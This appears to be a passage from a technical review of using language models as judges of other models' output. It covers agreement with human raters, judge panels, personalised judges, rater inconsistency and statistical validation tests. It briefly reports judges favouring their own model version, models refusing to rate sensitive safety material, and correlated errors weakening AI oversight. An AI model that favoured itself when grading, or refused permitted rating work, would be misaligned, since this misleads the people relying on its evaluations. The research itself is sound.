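Other disagreements on the daily-life benchmark look more like a lack of knowledge. When Watts and colleagues had GPT-4 score single answers, its kappa with people was 0.37 on health and finance questions but 0.24 on cultural ones. People's kappa with one another was nearly the same for both, at 0.49 and 0.47, so GPT-4 probably lacked some of the cultural background they had.

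GPT-4 was also worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes and invented content. When the human raters found hallucinations in both answers of a pair, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. The raters searched online to check the facts, while GPT-4 had only its prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as a subjective criterion, but part of the gap may come from this difference in evidence. A judge with a search tool might do better.

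Newer models still have trouble with grammar. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on sentences in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences that depended on rules English does not have, and kept the ones that were hardest for models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, so a judge with the same weakness would be too generous. Models can probably catch ordinary mistakes more easily than these.

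Burkert and colleagues evaluate translation without relying on the judge's knowledge of the other language. The candidate model translates an English text into that language and back again, and judges from three companies compare the two English versions. This can reveal lost meaning, but a faithful final English version does not guarantee that the translation into the other language was good.

### Training judges on human ratings

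Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to bring three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B) closer to people's ratings on the health benchmark. They trained the models on 5,683 human ratings and, in some versions, on 2,935 human choices between two answers. None of the training questions appeared in the test.

Before training, the judges' scores varied only about a third as much as people's. After training, they varied slightly more than people's, but the angle stayed between 87° and 88°. This angle covers all four criteria together and measures the worst-matched part, so it is larger than the angles for single criteria would be.

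A judge can spread its scores more widely without agreeing more with people. Suppose it gives three answers 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and after training gives them 0, 1 and 2. It now uses the whole scale, but the answers are still in the same order and evenly spaced. At most 3.5% of the change from training, measured in squared scores, moved the judges towards agreement with people. Most of the rest either widened the gaps between the scores they already gave or changed their scores in ways unrelated to people's. The average correlation with people rose only from 0.081 to 0.132.

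Putting up to three human-rated examples in the prompt, without training, gave mixed results. Sarvam-M's correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.184, while its best version trained without examples reached 0.136. For Gemma 3, examples and training worked about equally well (0.166 and 0.164), but Aya Expanse did worse with examples (0.019) than with training (0.107). A trained version of Sarvam-M with examples also reached 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5, which had no examples. Only versions of Sarvam-M that combined training with examples improved on all four criteria.

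Training may still be able to change a judge's priorities. FairJudge, for instance, gained seven percentage points of agreement with human annotators, though on different material. The ratings here may also have been hard to learn from, since nobody knows how much the health raters agreed with one another. If most of the variation in their ratings came from individual taste, even a perfect training method would have taught the judge little.

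### What averaging several judges can do

Averaging several judges can remove only the mistakes they do not share. This table shows the angle to the two-person average on the daily-life benchmark, where smaller is better:

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
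| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° |

On task quality, the average of two judges was already closer than one person. On the other two criteria, five judges together still did slightly worse than one person.

Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would close the remaining gap. This is probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor. The usual formula for averages closely reproduces the hallucination results for two to five judges. For eight judges with the same average quality and the same correlation with one another, it gives:

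0.291 × √(8 / (1 + 7 × 0.349)) = 0.44

This is the same correlation that one person reached, which is a low standard for eight judges, because averaging more people would bring the result closer to people's shared view. Averaging more judges would instead bring it closer to the judges' shared view, which by the earlier estimate correlates with people's at only 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability.

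Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

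The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and having them reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also become more similar as models become more capable, which would make panels less useful over time.

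### When a panel beats one large judge

An earlier paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), came to a more favourable conclusion about panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed more closely with human graders, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much.

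These judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the candidate's answer contained it. Mistakes on such a task are more likely to be made by a single judge, so a majority vote can correct them. GPT-4 seems to have relied too much on information outside the reference answer instead of just comparing the two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

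The panel was also hardly better than its best member, Claude 3 Haiku, which alone had kappas of 0.749, 0.894 and 0.873. The panel's advantage over GPT-4 therefore came largely from having better judges for this task, which fits Kohli's results. A panel is still useful when the best judge is unknown, because identifying it requires human ratings.

The panel also had an advantage when Verga and colleagues ranked whole models on difficult chat questions without reference answers. Its ranking correlated at 0.917 with the one from public votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's, partly because GPT-4 ranked another version of itself too highly. A panel from several companies can dilute this favouritism because its members favour different models, but it cannot dilute a preference that nearly all of them share, such as putting medical completeness ahead of what a family can afford.

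Few researchers working in less widely supported languages have checked whether their judges agree with people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most used a single judge, only one combined several judges' verdicts into a final label, and human checks were often inadequate. Adding judges is cheaper than adding human checks, but researchers would need several native speakers to rate the same answers to tell whether the extra judges bring the scores closer to people's.

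## Whose preferences: two panels of raters, and single persons

Asking more people to rate the same answers makes the average rating steadier, but the average still depends on who those people are. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with dietitians. A larger test on news summaries found a much wider gap between two groups of raters and had enough ratings to show that neither group was answering at random.

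### Three experts and five crowdworkers

For *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (November 2026), Diya Narayanan had six language models score the news summaries in SummEval, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had tested GPT-4. All six models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, and range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 programs that each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for the same four qualities, and the dataset keeps the two groups' ratings separate.

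This table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities:

| | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Judge with 32 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Average of the three experts | – | 0.04 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.76 | – |
| One crowdworker and the other four | – | 0.62 |

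The largest judge would seem fairly good if a paper reported only the 0.55 for the experts, and useless if it reported only the 0.04 for the crowd. Making the judge 64 times larger brought it much closer to the experts but no closer to the crowd. A weak judge therefore probably doesn't explain the low figures for the crowd, especially since the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better.

Careless crowdworkers are also an unlikely explanation. SummEval screened its crowdworkers, accepted only native English speakers and paid an average of $12 an hour. Their ratings also matched one another well, which would not happen if they had clicked at random.

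### How both panels can be reliable

Suppose two programs each summarise an article about a football final and an article about a tax rule. The experts care about how well each program wrote, while the crowdworkers respond to how interesting the article is:

| | Every expert | Every crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Football, program 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Football, program 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tax, program 1 | 4 | 2 |
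| Tax, program 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raters within each group agree perfectly, but the correlation between the groups is 0. The crowdworkers give both programs an average rating of 3, so nobody could use their ratings to decide which is better.

The real ratings show a weaker form of this pattern. The program that wrote a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were therefore responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

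That explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on. For coherence, Narayanan estimates the reliability of their average rating at 0.83, which means that about 83% of its variation would reappear with a similar set of crowdworkers. Article and program together account for about 13%. The rest of the repeatable variation may come from individual summaries or from the way SummEval collected the ratings. Length doesn't explain it, since its correlation with the crowd's ratings was at most 0.09. The crowdworkers also weren't simply rating general quality under all four headings, because their overall ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.07.

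Correcting for random disagreement among the raters, as with the Indian-language ratings, would not have exposed the problem here. With reliabilities of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, the result for coherence is:

0.040 / √(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.05

Both panels pass the usual reliability test, but the corrected correlation is still almost zero. Checking whether the ratings differ between programs at all would have shown that the crowd's ratings were the wrong standard for ranking programs.

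This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with more than two raters), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers, who rated once and alone, reached 0.49, slightly higher than the experts in their first round. The panels differed in both expertise and procedure, and we can't separate the effects of the two from these data.

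The result also comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found no other that allowed the same check on single items, mostly because they lack two identifiable groups who rated the same material. She cites a precedent from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems differently and some automatic measures agreed more closely with the professionals.

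### When the majority is not the user

Even a well-chosen panel yields an average, which may not describe any one person. Suppose three of a product's five users prefer brief answers and two prefer detailed ones. A judge that always picks the brief answer matches the majority every time, but it is wrong about two of the five users in every comparison, so it matches a randomly chosen user 60% of the time.

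If 500 users were divided in the same way, the majority verdict would be more certain, but a judge that matched it would be wrong about what 200 of them prefer. Physicians who disagree about an answer on HealthBench are applying the same criterion, but these users want different things, so the judge needs to be told whose preferences to apply.

### Judging from a profile

The simplest way to tell the judge whose preferences to apply is to describe the person in the prompt. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this with four models, the best of which was GPT-4. The judge received a profile with details such as age, country and occupation, and chose which of two responses that person had preferred or given. The researchers already knew the right answer from the person.

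GPT-4 was right in 72.5% of cases on average across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The average includes 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts in which one response openly matched a fact in the profile, which is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a preference. The other three datasets were harder. GPT-4 also rated its own certainty from 1 to 100, and the table separates the cases it rated at 80 or above:

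| What GPT-4 had to predict | All cases | Certain cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer (PRISM) | 72.8% | 90% of 120 | 70% of 871 |
| Answer to an opinion survey | 63.5% | 80% of 480 | 60% of 2,535 |
| Response to a distressing news story | 59.1% | 4 of 4 | 59% of 502 |

Dong and colleagues think the main cause is what they call persona sparsity, which means that the profile often contains nothing relevant to the choice. A judge that knows someone is a doctor, for example, can infer little about what they like to drink. Asking the judge how certain it is helps to find the cases where the profile is informative, but these were only 12% of the chatbot comparisons and 16% of the survey questions. It did not help with GPT-3.5, whose certain answers were hardly more accurate than its others.

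Another of their experiments suggests that profiles contributed even less than the accuracy figures imply. When GPT-4 received only the least important detail of each PRISM profile, it was still right 72.7% of the time, the same as with the full profile. It was probably picking the answer that most people would prefer. On the survey questions, the full profile raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

Crowdworkers given the same profiles as GPT-4 did about as well. On 300 survey questions, a majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. A stronger judge might therefore gain little from the same profiles.

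### Judging from past verdicts

A person's earlier verdicts should contain more relevant information than their age or occupation. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. They compared pairs of chatbot answers, judging helpfulness in one set of conversations and harmlessness in another, and chose A, B or neutral. For each set, 21 annotators made 100 judgements each, and ten people worked on both sets.

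Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The software had also logged what they clicked on and how long they looked at it.

To predict one annotator's verdict on a new pair, the researchers put one, two, four or eight of that person's earlier judgements into the judge's prompt, with or without the explanations and the logs. They drew these examples from 40 of the person's judgements and tested the judge on the other 60. The judge first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, was asked in a second prompt which answer they would prefer. The four judge models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

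The best overall setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken explanations. The general judge in this table is the same model without any examples:

| Correct predictions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among three labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| General judge | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge with one person's past verdicts | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The gains of 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points are statistically significant but probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose this setting from 64 based on its results on the same test items. Across all 64 settings, the average gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points.

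Part of the improvement comes from knowing the person. When the examples came from other annotators, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. Explanations helped most, perhaps because they show the judge what the person was looking for. The logs of clicks and viewing times usually made the predictions worse.

Even the best setting was wrong more than 40% of the time. He, Qi and colleagues also compared their method, PersonaJudge, with a baseline that always predicts a person's own most frequent label. PersonaJudge did 1.9 points worse than the baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was significant.

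The hardest test for the personalised judges is the 20% to 23% of items on which an annotator disagreed with the consensus. The judges matched the annotator on about 36% of these items, compared with 33% for random guessing and none for a judge that always predicted the consensus. The annotators who often disagreed with the others were also the hardest to predict, although they would benefit most from a personalised judge.

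It is unknown how much better a judge could do, because no annotator judged the same pair twice. If annotators would often change their verdicts on another day, no method could come close to matching them 100% of the time.

### Criteria that change during grading

People may also change their minds while grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's output and writes candidate judges for them, as prompts or short programs. The user grades a sample of outputs, and the tool keeps the candidates that agree best with those grades.

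Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have written them down in advance. Similarly, MagicSchool's team tightened its rule against excessive praise after seeing that the old one flagged good feedback.

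Criteria drift can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose someone grades 100 product descriptions and decides after the fortieth that an invented price should always mean a fail. If five of the first 40 contained invented prices and passed, a judge that applies the final rule perfectly will disagree with five of the 100 grades. Regrading the first 40 would remove the disagreement without any change to the judge. It would not help with faults that haven't appeared yet, so the rubric may need revising when the candidate model changes.

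### When more than one rating is reasonable

A person with settled criteria can still find two ratings equally defensible. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and the instructions may not specify which reading to use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making raters give one answer in such cases loses information that matters for choosing an LLM judge.

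Consider two invented comments. Raters who find both labels reasonable choose each of them half the time when they have to pick one:

| Share of raters | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 55% | 40% |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 45% | 30% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 30% |
| Choose "toxic" if they must pick one | 55% | 55% |
| Accept "toxic" as a reasonable label | 55% | 70% |

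A cautious website might want to remove any comment that at least 60% of raters could reasonably call toxic. Only the second comment meets that threshold, but the forced choices are identical for both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the missing information from forced choices alone, unless the task gives raters a defined option for every case, such as "maybe" when both labels are reasonable.

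Forced choices can also create a disagreement where none exists. Suppose people and a judge view the second comment the same way, but undecided people always pick "not toxic" and the judge, when undecided, always picks "toxic". Then 40% of people call the comment toxic while the judge does so 70% of the time, and their majority verdicts are opposite.

The researchers compared judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices, as is usual, then measured how well it did at a practical job, such as deciding which outputs to filter out. In the final version of their paper, which covers nine commercial models, judges picked this way did up to 31% worse than judges picked with a method that lets raters mark every reasonable answer. In an earlier version, which covers eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet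 ranked first on the toxicity task by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small's filtering decisions were the closest to people's.

These results depend on an assumption about the human raters. The models rated everything in both ways, but the existing human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the models. The loss can be as large as 31% under plausible conditions, but it could be smaller with real raters.

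The remedies take fairly little extra work. A task can include a well-defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or raters can mark all the labels they find reasonable. Where forced choices already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well in the simulations as having both for every item.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had rated the same material more than once. One gave the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

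The exchange comes from PRISM, the dataset on which GPT-4 had predicted preferences from profiles with 72.8% accuracy. PRISM contains 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person rated. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%, but the requests in a pair were less alike. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

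Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the material was exactly the same and the ratings were at least 15 points apart:

- In 25 cases they saw no basis for a preference, as with the greeting. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.
- In 14 cases the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
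- Four cases looked like mistakes in carrying out the task.
- One looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The sorting also depends on how the researchers read each case. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

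An unstable rating can still be informative. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a judge can reasonably learn that. But instability limits how well any judge can predict a single verdict. Suppose a person choosing between two answers repeats their own verdict 70% of the time. If their preference is equally strong on every question, the calculation used for the dietitians shows that they choose the answer they favour about 82% of the time. A judge that always predicted the favoured answer would still be wrong about 18% of the time. If PersonaJudge's annotators turned out to be this changeable, its errors would have to be interpreted differently.

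Inconsistent annotators can also shift the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, they gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than consistent annotators did, and excluding the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The rating scale may partly explain the lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a model trained on the ratings.

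### Predicting the spread of ratings

When raters disagree, a judge can predict the share who prefer each answer. For the five users above, it would report 60% for the brief answer and 40% for the detailed one. Unlike a single verdict, these shares show how divided the users are, and anyone who needs a verdict can still choose the answer with the larger share.

A common measure of how far a judge's probabilities are from people's ratings is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

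KL = sum over all labels of (people's share × log(people's share / judge's probability))

A judge that gives the brief answer a probability of 55% has a divergence of only 0.005 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives it 99% has a divergence of 1.18. Both pick the majority's answer, so they score the same on agreement rate, even though the second judge's probability is far too high.

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models from 2024 to predict the spread. For comparison, they also trained the same models on only the most frequent human label. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with GPT-4o, which received no extra training. Each cell gives the KL divergence, where lower is better, then how often the judge's most probable label matched the most frequent human one:

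| | SummEval | MT-Bench | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.82 / 35% | 2.48 / 69% | 1.75 / 86% | 1.16 / 84% |
| Qwen, untrained | 4.94 / 23% | 3.36 / 62% | 2.08 / 83% | 1.77 / 84% |
| Qwen, trained on one label | 0.74 / 46% | 0.83 / 63% | 0.72 / 93% | 0.74 / 89% |
| Qwen, trained on the spread | 0.52 / 47% | 0.68 / 64% | 0.31 / 93% | 0.23 / 89% |

Each item in SNLI and MNLI has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Training the judge on the spread of these labels brought its probabilities much closer to that spread but left its accuracy the same, so this training has almost no advantage over ordinary training for someone who wants only the most likely verdict. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the most frequent vote more often than either trained model did, but its probabilities were much further from the split in people's votes.

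Some of the untrained models' high divergence probably comes from overconfidence, because the measure heavily penalises a judge for giving a very low probability to a label that people chose. Flattening the probabilities by a fixed amount might correct part of this without teaching the judge anything about people. Chen and colleagues did not include this simpler method in their comparisons.

The spreads of human votes are also rough estimates. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one vote, too few to show how divided people would be. To keep the judge from learning chance results, the researchers altered the spreads slightly during training, always in the direction that made the judge's prediction fit worst. This helped on all four datasets, though it can't make up for the missing votes.

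SummEval has a different problem because its ratings, as the researchers describe them, come from both experts and crowdworkers. The spread of ratings they trained on therefore seems to combine two panels whose average ratings barely correlate. A judge could learn to predict that five raters will give a summary a 4 and three will give it a 2 without learning that the three are the experts.

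## Checking and correcting a judge with a limited number of human labels

After deciding whose ratings a judge should match, a developer needs enough of those ratings to check it. Many researchers collect very few. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. The median study used three experts to check its judge, and 13 used none. Some fields have very few experts to ask. Fandina, Amram and colleagues, who work on programs in COBOL and other old languages, warn in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) of a circular process in which an unchecked judge decides whether a model's output is good enough to use. Statistical methods can get more information from a small set of human labels, but the gain is limited.

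### Twenty tasks with different results

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on the next, so it needs a new check for each. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with people on 20 datasets, with more than 70,000 items in all. They named the collection JUDGE-BENCH, but it is unrelated to the JudgeBench of Tan and colleagues. These are some of the results for GPT-4o. The last column shows how well one person matched the combined rating of the group, where the data allowed an estimate:

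| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary answers | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions, answers designed to mislead | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Generated recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
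| English–German translations, 2020 | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | correlation | 0.22 | – |

The two translation datasets cover the same task and language pair, but the correlation was almost two thirds lower on one than on the other. On safety, GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Models sometimes refused to rate sensitive material, and the researchers replaced each missing rating with a random one. Random ratings pull kappa towards 0 but would not normally make it negative.

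The best judge also changed with the task. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on the SummEval summaries (0.54 against 0.35) and less on the 2020 translations (0.51 against 0.63). The 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, but there is little reason to expect newer judges to be equally good at every task.

Researchers often don't recheck a judge against human labels when only the language changes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes one paper that never compared its judge's verdicts with people's in French, German, Italian or Chinese. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Yorùbá and Telugu, and treated its preferences as correct.

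### Leaving out one person at a time

A kappa or a correlation doesn't tell a developer whether the judge is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or a no. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people chose the judge's label, and what share chose the left-out person's label.
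2. Count how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Run a significance test of whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's reduced figure. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
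5. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter threshold to make up for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Both the judge and the left-out person have to match the same people, as in the comparison for Indian languages.

Suppose three trained annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a judge each label the same 100 answers good or bad. The judge disagrees with all three annotators on 12 answers. Ana disagrees with everyone else, including the judge, on 14 answers, Ben on 9 and Carla on 2. On the other 63, all four agree or they split two against two. Both cases produce a tie between the judge and the annotator the test leaves out, whichever annotator that is.

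| Person left out | Judge closer to the others | Person closer to the others | Tie | Judge at least as good | Person at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 12 | 74 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 9 | 12 | 79 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Carla | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Ben leads the judge by 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03, with a standard error of 0.046. With the allowance of 0.15 for trained annotators, the test statistic is:

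t = (0.03 − 0.15) / 0.046 = −2.6

That is low enough for the judge to win against Ben. It also wins against Ana (t = −3.3) but not against Carla (t = −1.4), so it passes with wins against two of the three people.

With the 0.2 allowance for experts, the judge would have won against all three annotators, but it would have won against none of them if the developer had treated them as crowdworkers and allowed only 0.1. The argument for a larger allowance is that experts cost more, but it also lets a judge pass while falling further short of an expert than it could of a crowdworker. Because the choice of allowance can change the result, a developer should fix it before seeing the labels.

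### Ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and two small open models. The open models could not process images, so the researchers left them out of two of the tasks.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
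| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| How articles frame climate change | 4 trained annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained annotators | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
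| News summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

These results come from prompts without examples. When the prompt included four items with their majority labels, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval as well, probably because the examples showed them how people used the scale. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases.

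An overall pass can also hide differences between criteria. On the skin images, all the models passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On SummEval, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

A judge can fail the test just because there were too few labels to show that it is good enough, even if it is no worse than a person. The MT-Bench data had 120 items with about two ratings each, so leaving out one person usually left only one other person to compare with. GPT-4o still did at least as well as the left-out person on 77% of items, on average.

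A judge can pass this test and still miss most of the rare cases that matter, because the test counts all items equally. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for pairs that people would flag in BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs for testing grammar. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But only 5.5% of the pairs deserved a flag, so a checker that flagged nothing would have agreed about 94.5% of the time. The models found 9% to 20% of the pairs that deserved a flag, while a single person found 47%. Anyone who needs a judge for rare faults has to collect enough examples of those faults and measure how many the judge catches.

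### When each rater labels only a few items

The alternative annotator test needs people who each label many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people labelled only ten pairs each, which is too few to show a significant win for the judge over any one of them. The paper therefore dropped the pass-or-fail result and reported only how often the judge matched or beat the left-out person.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares panels instead of individuals, so it works without a record of who gave which label. For each item, it draws three human labels to form a human panel, then replaces one of them with the judge's label to form a mixed panel. It measures agreement within each panel by Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats this on several hundred random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the mixed panel's disagreement (1 minus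 alpha) is less than 10% higher than the human panel's. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement must be below 0.44, which means an alpha above 0.56.

They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of a model and a dataset passed. With the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed, though this figure is slightly inflated because the best method was chosen using the same items it was tested on. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On one dataset, about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but with even the best model on the panel, alpha fell to 0.61.

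One of the datasets has known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. The model was at least as accurate as the average person in nine combinations of model and prompt, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test works poorly when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. If the raters form two camps, the test mostly favors judges that agree with the larger one, so a developer who cares about both has to run it separately for each.

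For this kind of decision, about 100 items are often enough. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. Calderon and colleagues found similar numbers for their test. Most passes took fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, and between 100 and 150 when it was 0.1.

### Correcting the judge's average

Often a developer doesn't need to replace the raters and only wants to know a model's average score. Even a biased judge can help with that, because a few human labels show how large the bias is. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 outputs. People label 200 of the outputs, chosen at random, and their pass rate on those 200 is 12 percentage points below the judge's. The corrected score is:

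judge's average on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled outputs = 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It requires no assumption about why the judge is wrong, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, so labels for last year's model can't be used to correct the judge's scores for this year's.

Suppose the 200 labels look like this:

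| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 134 | 32 | 166 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

People passed 71% of the sample. The judge passed 83% of it but only 80% of all the outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from 71% to 68%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one for each average:

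variance ≈ variance of the judge's scores / 10,000 + variance of (human − judge) / 200

≈ 0.16 / 10,000 + 0.186 / 200 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00093

The second part makes up 98% of the total. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 74%. A million more judge verdicts would hardly narrow it, but another 600 human labels would roughly halve its width.

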